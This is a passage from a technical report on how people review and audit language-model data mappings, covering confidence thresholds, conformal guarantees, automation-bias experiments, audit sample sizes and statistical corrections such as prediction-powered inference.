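| Most confident | 97.6% | 500 | 12 |

If the expert reads 200 mappings at random and catches every error among them, they will find about 16 errors and leave 64. If they read the 200 with the lowest confidence, they will find 50 and leave 30. Accuracy rises from 92% to 93.6% with random review and to 97% with review sorted by confidence.

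Sorted review misses all 12 errors in the most confident group, whereas random review would probably find two or three of them. Calibration doesn't solve this problem, because an average confidence of 97.6% correctly implies that about 12 of the 500 mappings are wrong but doesn't show which ones. A random audit of the unread mappings can check that estimate.

The signal in this example has an AUROC of about 0.77, better than any signal in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. In that study, the lowest AUROC for a model's stated confidence was 0.53. With a signal that weak, the 200 least confident mappings might contain only about 20 errors, barely more than a random selection of 200.

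The expert could also divide the time. Suppose they read the 150 mappings with the lowest confidence and the 50 most common of the rest. They find 42 errors in the first group and two in the second, or 44 in total instead of 50. But if each of those two errors affects 1,000 rows, and each of the eight errors they no longer find affects ten, dividing the time corrects 2,000 more rows and leaves 80 wrong that the expert would otherwise have corrected.

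### Setting a threshold

A team whose reading time isn't fixed can use a labelled sample to choose a confidence threshold and have a person read every mapping that scores below it.

1. Draw a random sample of mappings from the real process and have experts map the same items without seeing the model's answers.
2. Record whether each of the model's mappings was right, along with its confidence.
3. Sort the sample by confidence.
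4. For each possible threshold, count how many mappings a person would have to read and how many errors would remain unread.
5. Choose a threshold that fits the decision rule or the error rate that the project can accept.
6. Test the chosen threshold on a second labelled sample.

In the invented example, reading the 200 least confident mappings leaves an error rate of 3.75% among the rest. To reduce it to 2.4%, the expert would have to read 500. If the project needs a rate below 1%, an expert selecting mappings by confidence would have to read many more.

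The second sample matters because a threshold may look best on one sample partly by chance. Even if none of 100 sampled mappings above the threshold is wrong, the true error rate there could be about 3%. A person should read mappings that are common or define a study group, even if they are above the threshold.

### What a coverage guarantee promises

Some methods, usually conformal prediction, set the threshold to statistically guarantee a result, such as flagging at least 90% of errors.

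Suppose a team has 19 mappings that experts found to be wrong. It ranks them from most to least suspicious and sets the threshold for flagging at the score of the 18th. If a new error is of the same kind, it is equally likely to fall into any of 20 positions: above all 19, between two adjacent ones, or below them all. In 18 of these positions, the new error is at least as suspicious as the threshold, so the chance of flagging it is at least 90%.

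A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 known errors. If 8% of mappings are wrong, the team would need to label about 1,240 mappings to find that many, which is more than the whole job in the example contains.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so results can be worse for one batch or one type of field. It doesn't limit false alarms, so a process that sends every mapping to a person would meet any target. It covers only whether errors are flagged, and a reviewer may still approve a flagged mistake.

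Most importantly, it assumes that the labelled and new mappings are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together and drawn the labelled ones at random. This may not hold if the labelled mappings come from one hospital and the new ones from another that uses different abbreviations. Changing the model, prompt or vocabulary can also break the assumption.

### How much correction ReDD needed

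*Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of method in ReDD, a system that extracts tables from text documents. A Qwen model extracts the values. Small classifiers then examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing each value, and predict whether the value is wrong. People or stronger models correct the values that ReDD flags. The method works only when the model's activations are accessible, which excludes most commercial services.

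The paper's headline result is that extraction errors fell from up to 30% to below 1%. The 30% is the share of rows with an error on difficult datasets, but the detailed results count individual values. Across the five datasets, 6% to 19% of values were wrong before correction and 1.0% to 2.1% were wrong afterwards at the default settings, so none of the datasets went below 1%.

For Spider, a database benchmark that the researchers rewrote as text, they also report how much review each level of accuracy required.

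| Share reviewed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.8% |
| 4.9% | 94.7% |
| 9.2% | 97.5% |
| 31% | 99.8% |

Increasing the figure from 97.5% to 99.8% more than tripled the amount of reading. The paper's counts of false alarms don't fit these percentages, so they are only a rough guide to the workload. Harder documents need more correction. On legal contracts, almost 19% of the extracted values were wrong, and the published rates imply that ReDD flagged about 22% of all values at the default settings.

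The team also needs labelled data before it starts. ReDD used 200 labelled entries per question, 50 to train the classifiers and 150 to set the threshold. Labelling 200 entries is a modest amount of work for a question with thousands of rows, but on one dataset the average result had only 100 rows. Labels from a group of stronger models gave almost the same accuracy as human labels, so using them could reduce the work for people.

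ReDD removed many more errors than simpler methods did, with a similar number of false alarms. On Spider, correcting the values it flagged removed 84% of errors, compared with 29% for a method based on stated confidence and 15% for one based on agreement across runs. This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain information about errors that its answers don't show. The Spider documents may have been easier than real ones, though, because GPT-5 wrote them from existing tables.

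The evidence for the guarantee is less clear. The published procedure sets the threshold using right and wrong values together, which would normally guarantee a rate only for all values combined. Since most values are right, the rate for errors alone could be lower. In practice, ReDD removed 82% to 89% of the errors on the five datasets, close to its default target of 85%.

### Keeping only high scores

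A process can also discard low-scoring mappings instead of sending them to a person. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline for the risks that large US companies disclose in their annual reports. A language model extracts each risk with a supporting quotation, and a search model assigns the quotation to the most similar of 140 categories. The search always returns a category, even when none fits. An LLM judge then scores each match from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps only those scored 4 or 5.

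Filtering by the judge's score kept 10,688 of 16,615 matches, or 64%. Only 3.6% scored 3, so lowering the threshold by one point would have changed little. Most of the discarded matches scored 1 or 2, which suggests that the judge classed them as clearly wrong, but some of them weren't.

In the category for approval of drugs and medical devices, 179 matches scored below 4. About 30% of these were genuine approval risks that mentioned European or British regulators. The category's description named only the US regulator, the FDA, and the judge scored risks involving other regulators as a poor fit. As a result, the data would tend to understate approval risks for companies that sell in Europe.

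Dolphin and colleagues had an AI agent look for patterns in the rejected matches and rewrite the description to include other regulators. The new wording was better at separating suitable quotations from unsuitable ones on test cases the agent had assembled. This is a good use of low scores because one faulty description can cause dozens of rejections. A person could do the same by reading a few rejected mappings from each category instead of reading thousands in order of score.

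The researchers checked the final data by comparing companies. Those in the same industry had risk profiles 63% more similar than those in different industries, so the categories contain real information. But the comparison doesn't show how many accepted matches were wrong, and the researchers didn't score the pipeline against matches made by people. An error that affected every bank the same way would make banks look more alike and improve the result.

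A filter like this suits a search tool, where a missing risk may matter less than a false one. It is more likely to mislead someone who counts the results, because a discarded mapping looks the same as a risk the company never mentioned. Keeping the rejected mappings in a separate list, with their scores and reasons, would let an analyst tell the two apart.

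## Reviewing a model's mappings: what people catch and miss

Having a person review a mapping helps only if they notice when it is wrong. The earlier cost calculation assumed that an expert catches 80% of the errors they read. In experiments, this rate depends heavily on the type of error, and a wrong suggestion can lead people to make mistakes they wouldn't have made alone.

### People and an agent on the same notes

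*Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares how people, an AI agent and the two together mapped 2,261 short clinical notes to SNOMED CT codes. Doctors at Seoul National University Hospital wrote the notes in Korean, English or a mixture to explain why a patient's case was complex. Half the notes had no more than two words. About half needed more than one code, including "ESKD on NIPD", which means kidney failure treated with overnight dialysis.

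The agent used GPT-4 Turbo to translate each note and expand its abbreviations, then retrieved the 20 closest codes. Three health information managers first coded every note without the agent. About four months later, they coded the same notes again with the agent's candidates on the screen, and they could still search SNOMED CT themselves. A separate panel of experts created the reference standard.

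| | Agent alone | People alone | People with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First code is right | 70.1% | 83.7% | 86.8% |
| At least one of the first five codes is right | 87.4% | 86.9% | 90.0% |
| Share of the note's codes found | 62.0% | 63.2% | 67.4% |
| Minutes per note | 0.19 | 1.57 | 0.72 |

The first row is the study's main accuracy figure, which gives full credit if the first code chosen is any of those the note needs. A mapper could therefore miss the dialysis in "ESKD on NIPD" and still get full credit. The third row is stricter. If a note needs two codes, it counts how many of them are among the first two chosen. On notes that needed several codes, people found 44% of the codes on their own and 49% with the agent.

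The gain of 3.1 percentage points in the first row also varied between mappers. One improved from 85.2% to 90.7%, and another only from 82.6% to 83.9%. The second mapper did slightly worse with the agent on the stricter measure, though that could be chance.

The 0.72 minutes include the agent's processing; each mapper's own time fell to 0.53 minutes per note. The saving is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the mappers reported their own times in the first round, while software timed the assisted round. The mappers had already seen every note by the assisted round, and no group coded the notes twice without the agent, so practice may explain part of the gains in accuracy and speed.

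### Why the mappers agreed less

The three mappers agreed much less when they had the agent's help. Lee and colleagues measured agreement as the number of codes that two mappers both chose, divided by the number that either chose. If one mapper chooses codes A and B and another chooses B and C, their agreement is one-third.

| Notes that need | People alone | People with the agent |
|---|---|---|
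| One code | 0.969 | 0.836 |
| Several codes | 0.862 | 0.450 |

Lee and colleagues say agreement fell because the candidate list showed the mappers more valid codes, so they could choose different codes that were each correct. This is plausible, since SNOMED CT contains overlapping codes and accuracy rose.

Part of the drop probably occurred simply because the mappers chose different numbers of codes. With the agent, one mapper chose 3,723 codes, while the other two chose 2,634 and 2,540. If one person chooses three codes for a note and another chooses only one of those three, their agreement is 0.33 even though they don't contradict each other. The mapper who chose the most codes also found the most correct ones, so some of the disagreement came from codes that the others had missed.

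The formula also counts two blank answers as perfect agreement. If the mappers had left some of the same notes blank when they worked alone, the candidate list could have lowered their agreement just by giving them something to choose. Agreement could also have fallen because some mappers accepted a wrong candidate and others didn't. Experts could estimate how much each cause contributed by classifying a sample of the disagreements as valid alternatives, omissions or errors.

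Without the agent, the mappers agreed almost perfectly on notes that needed one code, but only about 83% of their codes matched the reference. Unless the reference was wrong, they must have given the same wrong answer to many notes. All three followed the same guidelines, which may have led them to the same mistakes.

### Time saved and work left over

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, report a larger time saving at Kakao Healthcare, a South Korean company that maps terms for university hospitals. After its six-person team adopted the tool, the average time to map an item fell from 10 minutes to 2.4, and the time to resolve an error during review from 8 minutes to 2. Staff still mapped 70% of items manually, down from 100%. The tool resolved most of the rest by finding an exact match in SNOMED CT or among mappings the hospitals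 had already confirmed.

These figures compare the team's work before and after the change, so growing experience may account for some of the improvement. The headline 90% reduction in workload applies only to assembling the final table, where the time per dataset fell from 30 minutes to 3. The time savings also don't show whether the team let more errors through, since reviewers who read less carefully because they trusted a tool would save time too.

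*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* provides better evidence that faster coding can be just as accurate. In its 13-week randomized trial, AI assistance significantly reduced the time ten certified specialists took to assign codes from the US version of ICD-10, without lowering their accuracy.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Model suggestions can raise people's average accuracy even if the wrong ones mislead them. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 mappings right. People working alone get 80% right, both where the model is right and where it is wrong. When they see the model's suggestions, they get 95% right where the suggestion is right and 50% where it is wrong.

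| Correct mappings | Model right (900) | Model wrong (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| People with suggestions | 855 | 50 | 905 |

The suggestions cut the number of errors from 200 to 95. But where the model is wrong, reviewers get 30 fewer mappings right than they would without suggestions. These new errors are hard to find later because a reviewer has approved the model's answer. At these rates, the suggestions lower accuracy if the model is right less than two-thirds of the time.

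*When CQs Go Wrong* (2026) describes a test of OE-Assist, a tool for checking whether an ontology contains the information needed to answer a question. Nineteen ontology engineers made these judgements with and without suggestions from a language model. Correct suggestions improved their performance, but incorrect ones made it worse than with no suggestion.

An earlier experiment with radiologists shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to categories on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested categories, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

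| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Experience reduced it, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is with getting a correct suggestion, not with having no suggestion, so it doesn't show how far wrong suggestions pulled the radiologists below their unaided accuracy.

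### Which errors people notice

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and decided whether each figure was correct. The researchers had planted several kinds of error.

| Planted error | Share caught | Similar error in a data mapping |
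|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | A mistyped code |
| A figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% | A value copied from a neighbouring field |
| A figure that broke the definition in the instructions | 31% | A field with a plausible name but the wrong definition |

The definition was at the bottom of every screen, yet most participants missed the errors that depended on it. They also had trouble recognising correct answers. On one table, only 21% of participants accepted the AI's correct figure; checking it required specialist knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity.

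Every participant saw suggestions, so these results don't separate automation bias from task difficulty. The participants also weren't emissions experts. Still, the catch rate affects which mappings are worth reviewing. If an expert caught only 31% of errors, reviewing the mapping for "II" in the earlier example would save $1.24 on average, less than the $2 the review costs.

Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). People might report more errors if a review screen let them mark a mapping as wrong without finding a replacement. But some of the extra rejections would be mistaken, so someone should check them before changing the data.

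People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

Suggestions can also change people's answers when there is no single right one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions. Suggestions from language models didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the models'. The models' F1 scores on some labels were up to 0.56 higher when measured against these assisted labels than against labels from people who had worked alone.

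A mapping team could make the same mistake by testing a model against mappings that experts had approved after seeing its suggestions.

### Sixteen disputes and sixteen reversals

A model's explanation can inform a reviewer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it is hard to tell which happened. The team, at Amazon, needed to decide whether one skill is essential to another. For example, they judged that mentoring always requires verbal communication but only sometimes requires written communication.

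Four annotators independently labelled 973 pairs of skills and all agreed on only 22%. They settled the rest in discussions that took about four minutes per pair. The researchers then compared the final labels with a Claude model's answers on 324 pairs and found 16 disagreements. Annotators from the original discussions reread these pairs along with the model's reasons, taking about a minute for each, and sided with the model every time.

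Itoku and colleagues conclude that the model had found mistakes in the annotators' labels. This is credible because the annotators' first labels matched the eventual consensus only 69% of the time. The model's labels also differed from theirs in both directions, so the annotators weren't simply too strict or too lenient.

The model's reasons may also have swayed the annotators, who read them without an equally detailed case for their own label. Many of the disputes were close calls, where a fluent argument could easily change a judgement. In seven of them, the annotators had called a skill essential and the model had rated it "usually necessary", one step below the "always necessary" that the label required.

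A blinded test with new experts could distinguish between the two explanations. It would hide which answer came from the model and mix the disputed pairs with others whose answers are well established.

| What the experts see | Likely result if the old labels were wrong | Likely result if the reasons swayed people |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers to a disputed pair, without reasons | They mostly choose the model's answer | They show no clear preference for it |
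| Both answers, each with a reason of similar length and style | They mostly choose the model's answer | They show no clear preference for it |
| An established pair, with a persuasive reason for the wrong answer | They mostly reject the wrong answer | They often accept it |

The third condition matters most to someone planning a review process, because it measures how often a good argument leads reviewers to accept a bad mapping. Both explanations could be partly true, and the test would need more than 16 disputes to measure how much each contributes.

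### When the human labels were wrong

*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that a model can expose human errors. GPT-4 Turbo read hospital admission notes and decided whether each patient had recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility. It gave a reason for each answer and quoted the relevant text.

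At Johns Hopkins Hospital, trained reviewers had already labelled 1,067 notes, and the model disagreed with them on 44. It found a facility stay in 41 notes that the reviewers had marked negative, and found none in three notes that they had marked positive. The researchers reread the notes and decided that the model was right about 35 of the 41 and two of the three.

With these corrections, about 93% of the patients the model flagged had lived in a facility, up from 52% under the original labels. The reviewers had marked 48 patients as residents, but the corrected count is at least 81.

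The researchers could see the model's reasons here too, so the test wasn't blinded. But a quotation is easier to check than an argument about whether a skill is essential, because a reviewer can look in the note for a statement that the patient came from a care facility. The researchers checked 117 notes, including the disputed ones, and found that the model had quoted all of them accurately.

Goodman and colleagues reread only the notes on which the model and the reviewers disagreed, so they would not have found a facility stay that both had missed. The researchers therefore didn't adjust their official accuracy figures. A mapping team that corrects its reference standard this way should also reread a sample of the agreements, because correcting only the disagreements can only raise the model's measured accuracy.

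### What reviewers see in BDIViz

BDIViz shows reviewers the values in each column, along with its heatmap and explanations. In the study with twelve experts, each did two tasks, one in BDIViz and one with their usual tools, such as Excel or Python. Each task was to match 15 to 18 columns to a schema with more than 450 fields. Wu and colleagues provided the matching algorithms' results for both tasks, so the comparison mainly tests how BDIViz presents and explains candidate matches. Accuracy averaged 87.7% with BDIViz and 58.2% without it.

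This is a large improvement, but the study doesn't show how much of it came from the heatmap, the column values or the explanations. The participants were 21 to 27 years old and had about two years' experience on average, so people who know a standard well might gain less.

The explanations are not always reliable. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues had language models judge the 200 wrong matches with the highest similarity scores, and the models accepted up to 38% of them. Participants in the user study liked the explanations, and one reported feeling "more informed, confident, and comfortable" because of them. The overall accuracy figure doesn't show what participants did when an explanation supported a wrong match.

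An explanation helped an expert using BDIViz on a 179-column endometrial dataset choose between age at diagnosis and age at onset. The expert read in the explanation that GDC uses "onset" for the start of an exposure. Nobody had caught this in the Harmonia demonstration.

The same expert also accepted a match that is probably wrong. In 15 minutes, they confirmed 19 known matches and added ten that an earlier manual mapping had missed. One of these new matches pairs Num_full_term_pregnancies with pregnancy_count, which GDC defines as the number of times a person has become pregnant. The expert checked the column's values (1, 2, 3 and "4 or more"), which do fit this description. But a woman with one full-term pregnancy and two miscarriages would have a 1 in the source column, when her pregnancy count should be 3.

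### Review procedures and the evidence for them

If reviewers choose a mapping before they see the model's, the suggestion can't influence their first answer. Experiments usually show the suggestion from the start, so there is little direct evidence on how well this works in practice. The argument for it is based instead on the harm that wrong suggestions do.

It also loses much of the time saving. At the speeds in the Seoul study, a person would need about 26 hours to code 1,000 notes alone and nine hours with candidates. A team could reserve this method for reference samples and for mappings that define a study group. Reviewers should record their first answer before they see the suggestion, so the team can tell how often the suggestion changes their minds.

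**Showing ranked alternatives.** A ranked list encourages reviewers to compare options instead of accepting or rejecting a single one. The Seoul and BDIViz results support this, although neither study compared a list with a single suggestion. The list may also omit the right answer. In the Seoul study, none of the agent's 20 candidates was right for about 8% of the notes, and the mappers found 21% of their codes by searching SNOMED CT themselves. A review screen should therefore include a search box and a "no match" option.

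**Showing source evidence.** A reviewer needs definitions as well as names and values, as the pregnancy example shows, although values can be enough when two columns use different notation. In a lung cancer dataset, for example, an expert using BDIViz could tell two tumour stage columns apart because one contained values like "IB" and the other "T2aN0M0".

Leaving fields off the review screen can create disputes. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 turn developers' written rules about software into a form a program could check. The model had to decide, for example, which folder "the GUI" referred to, much as a schema matcher links a name to a field. A second reviewer rejected six of 40 translations, and five of those rejections arose because the review sheet left out two of the fields.

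Showing reviewers what a mapping does to the data can also help. Ghimire reviewed all 184 translated rules against the original sentences, then looked more closely at the 51 that the code seemed to violate and found 15 whose translation was wrong or incomplete. Someone reviewing value mappings could similarly compare a few converted rows with the originals, where a stage II patient listed as stage III would be easier to spot.

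Knowing the data also helps reviewers catch errors. A researcher interviewed for *LLM Adoption in Data Curation Workflows* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already read so much of the data that they could tell a model's summary was wrong. The researcher warned that a new team going straight to language models might not notice. Reading some raw records before a review would give people some of that familiarity.

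A team can plant wrong mappings in the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures the reviewers' performance, which approval rates don't. If they catch 16 of 20, the catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The planted errors should include wrong definitions as well as typing mistakes. The team must remove all the planted errors before using the data.

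Planting errors may not make people more careful. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three correct ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups judged later figures. Telling reviewers which errors they missed might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

A second reviewer adds most when they work independently. In the study of software rules, the second reviewer saw the first reviewer's labels and the model's reasons, and accepted 122 of 126 labels in the three main checks. Ghimire and Damian acknowledge that the two might have agreed less if they had labelled the items separately. Independent reviewers with the same training, like the Seoul mappers, can still share errors, so a second reviewer from another institution might catch more.

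*Continuous Ontology Assurance through External Resources* (Lämmel, 2026) describes a project that links 600 entries about software languages and tools to Wikipedia articles. A language model judged 287 existing links to be sound, proposed replacing 204 and suggested links for 109 entries that had none. A person reviewed the replacements, but read only the first ten of the 109 new links before approving them all. Nobody checked the 287 links that the model had judged sound.

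The number of entries with valid links rose from 405 to 600. An entry counts as valid if it has exactly one link to an English Wikipedia article, even if the article is about the wrong thing. Software had confirmed that the articles existed, and Lämmel left a closer check of their relevance to a later step.

Ten proposals are too few to justify approving all 109. Even if the person had chosen the ten at random and all were right, about a quarter of the batch could still be wrong. The first ten in a list may also be unusually easy or all of one type. To be reasonably confident that fewer than 5% were wrong, the person would have needed to read about 45 randomly chosen proposals and find no errors. Reading the other 64 at a minute each would then take only about another hour.

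## Auditing accepted mappings and recording every change

Reading every mapping that a checker flags doesn't reveal how many of the others are wrong. In the UniProt study, perfect reviewers who read only the answers that the judge flagged would have left 313 errors among the 2,709 unflagged answers, or about 12%. A random sample of 100 unflagged answers would probably have contained about 12 errors.

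An audit should sample the mappings that people accepted as well as those a model accepted, because human reviewers miss errors. Software should select the sample. SSSOM's *Identifying mapping records*, a guide to a standard file format for mappings, warns that people and language models are both bad at producing random numbers.

As in other reviews, the auditor should map each sampled item before seeing the accepted mapping. Planting a few errors in the sample can show how often the auditor misses them.

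### What a clean sample can support

Suppose an auditor reads n randomly chosen mappings and finds no errors. If a share p of all the mappings is wrong, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean mappings, the limit is 3 / 300, so the team can claim an error rate of at most about 1%, but not zero. If exactly 1% of the mappings were wrong, about one in 20 samples of that size would still be clean.

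| Mappings read, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SSSOM's *Confidence*, another guide to the same format, suggests estimating a set's accuracy from a random sample of at least 50 to 100 mappings. That is enough to detect a set with many errors, but even if a sample of 100 has none, the 95% upper limit on the set's error rate is still about 3%. For a sample of 300, the limit is about 1% with no errors and about 1.6% with one.

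The size of the full set hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. A sample of 300 mappings with no errors supports almost the same claim about a set of 4,000 as about a set of 4 million.

The rule also holds only if the auditor recognises every error. If an auditor who catches 80% of errors finds none in 300 mappings, the limit rises to 1.25%. In the greenhouse gas experiment, people caught 31% of the errors that broke a written definition. At that rate, the limit would be about 3.2%. Giving the auditor better source documentation could therefore improve the audit more than a larger sample would.

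### A stratified audit of 4,000 mappings

A simple random sample may contain very few of the mappings a team most wants to know about, such as those an agent changed. A stratified audit divides the mappings into groups and samples each group separately. In this invented example, the team has 4,000 mappings and reads 400.

| Group | Mappings | Read | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
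| Unchanged by the agent | 3,400 | 150 | 3 | 2% | 68 |
| AI-corrected | 500 | 150 | 12 | 8% | 40 |
| Left blank | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| Total | 4,000 | 400 | 35 | 3.2% | 128 |

A blank counts as wrong if the agent should have filled it. For each group, the team multiplies the error rate in the sample by the number of mappings in the group, then adds the results. Dividing the 35 errors by the 400 sampled mappings would give 8.75%, which is far too high because the team read a much larger share of the groups with the most errors.

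The unchanged mappings have the lowest error rate, but they account for more than half of the estimated errors. An audit of only the agent's corrections and the blanks would have missed those errors.

The 3.2% estimate has an approximate 95% range of 1.3% to 5.1% of the mappings, or 50 to 205 errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unchanged group, where three errors in 150 are compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 5.7%. Reading 234 unchanged mappings and 66 corrected ones would take the same time and reduce the margin of error from about 77 errors to 66. It would also make the estimate for the agent's corrections less precise, so the best split depends on whether the team needs that estimate or the overall one more.

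These are shares of mappings, not of rows. To estimate how many rows are wrong, the team can draw a random sample of rows, which will include common values more often.

### Comparing values from before and after a correction

The audit found 12 errors among the 150 AI-corrected mappings it read. Without the earlier values, the auditor can't tell whether the agent introduced those errors or failed to fix them. If the team has kept the earlier values, the auditor can judge both versions. Suppose this is the result:

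| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the change | 120 | 5 |
| Right before the change | 18 | 7 |

The agent recovered 120 mappings and corrupted seven. It also replaced five wrong answers with other wrong answers, and 18 acceptable answers with equally acceptable alternatives. At the same rates, all 500 corrections would include about 400 recoveries and 23 corruptions, though the number of corruptions could plausibly be from 10 to 47.

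This table alone can't give accurate recovery and corruption rates, because it omits the mappings that the agent didn't change. Calculated from the table, the recovery rate is 96% (120 of 125) and the corruption rate is 28% (7 of 25). The unchanged mappings include about 68 wrong ones that the agent missed and 3,332 right ones that it left alone. With these included and the blanks set aside, the recovery rate is about 82% and the corruption rate is about 0.7%.

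The corrections helped in this example, but the auditor should still read the seven corruptions together because they may have a common cause. If most of them involve date fields, the team could stop the agent from changing dates and keep the other corrections.

### Using an audit to correct an analysis

An audit can also improve the statistics researchers calculate from the mapped data. Even a low error rate can distort a regression if the errors are more common in some groups than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

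If the audit traces most of the errors to one mapping, such as "II" to "Stage III", the team should fix that mapping and rerun the analysis. Statistical correction is more useful for scattered errors that the team can't find individually. To use it, the team must audit the records in the analysis, such as patient records, rather than the mappings.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that measures the average error in the audited records and subtracts it from the estimate for the rest. For an average or a percentage, the calculation is:

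corrected estimate = average of the mapped values in the unaudited records − average of (mapped value − expert's value) in the audited records

Suppose a team audits 500 of 10,000 cancer patients, and 30% truly have advanced cancer. The table shows what happens when the mapped data contain a large error and when they contain a small one.

| | Large error | Small error |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer in the mapped data | 50% | 32% |
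| Average error in the audited records | 20 points | 2 points |
| Corrected estimate | 30% ± 3.6 | 30% ± 1.5 |
| Estimate from the 500 audited patients alone | 30% ± 4.0 | 30% ± 4.0 |

The method removes the bias in both cases, but the mapped data add little precision when many of them are wrong. When the mapped data are very poor, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the audited records alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by automatically setting the weight given to the model's output.

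The correction has to match the analysis. In the earlier two-hospital example, subtracting the average error of 20 percentage points from both hospitals would fix the overall rate of advanced cancer but leave the false gap between them. The team would need to correct each hospital separately or use the regression version of the method.

Egami and colleagues propose design-based supervised learning, which handles audits that sample some groups more heavily than others. It first trains a statistical model on the audited records to predict the expert's answer from the mapped value and other information. It then gives each record an adjusted value:

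- For an unaudited record, the adjusted value is the prediction.
- For an audited record, it is the prediction + (expert's answer − prediction) / chance of being audited.

Suppose ten patients have early-stage cancer, but the statistical model gives each a 0.9 probability of advanced cancer. Each patient has a 10% chance of being audited, and the auditor reads one record. The nine unaudited patients keep the value 0.9, and the audited patient gets 0.9 + (0 − 0.9) / 0.1, or −8.1. The ten values add up to zero, the true number of advanced cases. Because a value of −8.1 means nothing for an individual patient, these values belong in the analysis, not in patient records.

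The two methods make different assumptions about how the team chose the audited records:

| | Prediction-powered inference | Design-based supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of records | In the basic version, audited and unaudited records come from the same population, as in a simple random sample | The team knows each record's chance of selection, which is above zero and can differ between groups |
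| Predictions | Can be biased, but must come from a model that didn't learn from these records | Can be biased, but each record's prediction must come from a statistical model trained on other records |
| Expert's answers | Correct | Correct |

A team can easily break these assumptions by accident. If it puts audited records in the prompt as examples, the language model will probably do better on those records than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. The correction will also be too small if someone fixes the audited errors before calculating it. A correction based on one hospital's records may be wrong for another.

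The benefit over expert labels alone is often modest. In a test on US congressional bills, design-based supervised learning reduced the typical error by 14% compared with expert labels alone, and by 31% when GPT-3 had seen five examples before labelling the bills. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets. On average, both did better than expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually had the smaller error, but on one dataset it did worse than expert labels alone. The researchers used at least 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable with fewer.

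Small audits are an even bigger problem for corrections that rely on a judge's estimated error rates. In a simulation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a sample of 20 labelled items contained only about three positive cases, and the estimate of how often the judge recognised a positive case was typically off by 30 percentage points.

Statistical correction can also hide real effects. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined 2,361 hypothesis tests on text labelled by language models, and found that corrections reduced false findings but caused researchers to miss more true ones. Using 100 human labels was better for avoiding false findings than using 100,000 model labels. A team with a small audit may therefore do best to report the result from the audited records alone, with its wide margin of error.

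### When the auditors are wrong

Both methods treat the expert's answer as correct, which is doubtful for difficult mappings. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) propose a second layer of checking, in which ordinary reviewers label every audited item and a senior expert then makes the final decision on a random subset. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the reviewers' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the analysis. In experiments, it reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the senior expert's decisions, provided the reviewers' labels contained useful information.

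The senior expert can concentrate on items where the reviewers disagree, but must also check some where they agree, because otherwise nobody can correct for mistakes that both reviewers made. For the laboratory test mappings that LabBridge's developers used as a reference, a senior physician settled only the disagreements between two students. Under the method Chew and Williams propose, the physician would also have decided a random sample of the agreements, with a known chance of selection.

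### What each record should contain

To make an audit like this possible, the team should record each mapping's source value, first proposal, later changes and the reasons for them, model and vocabulary versions, reviewer, and current status.

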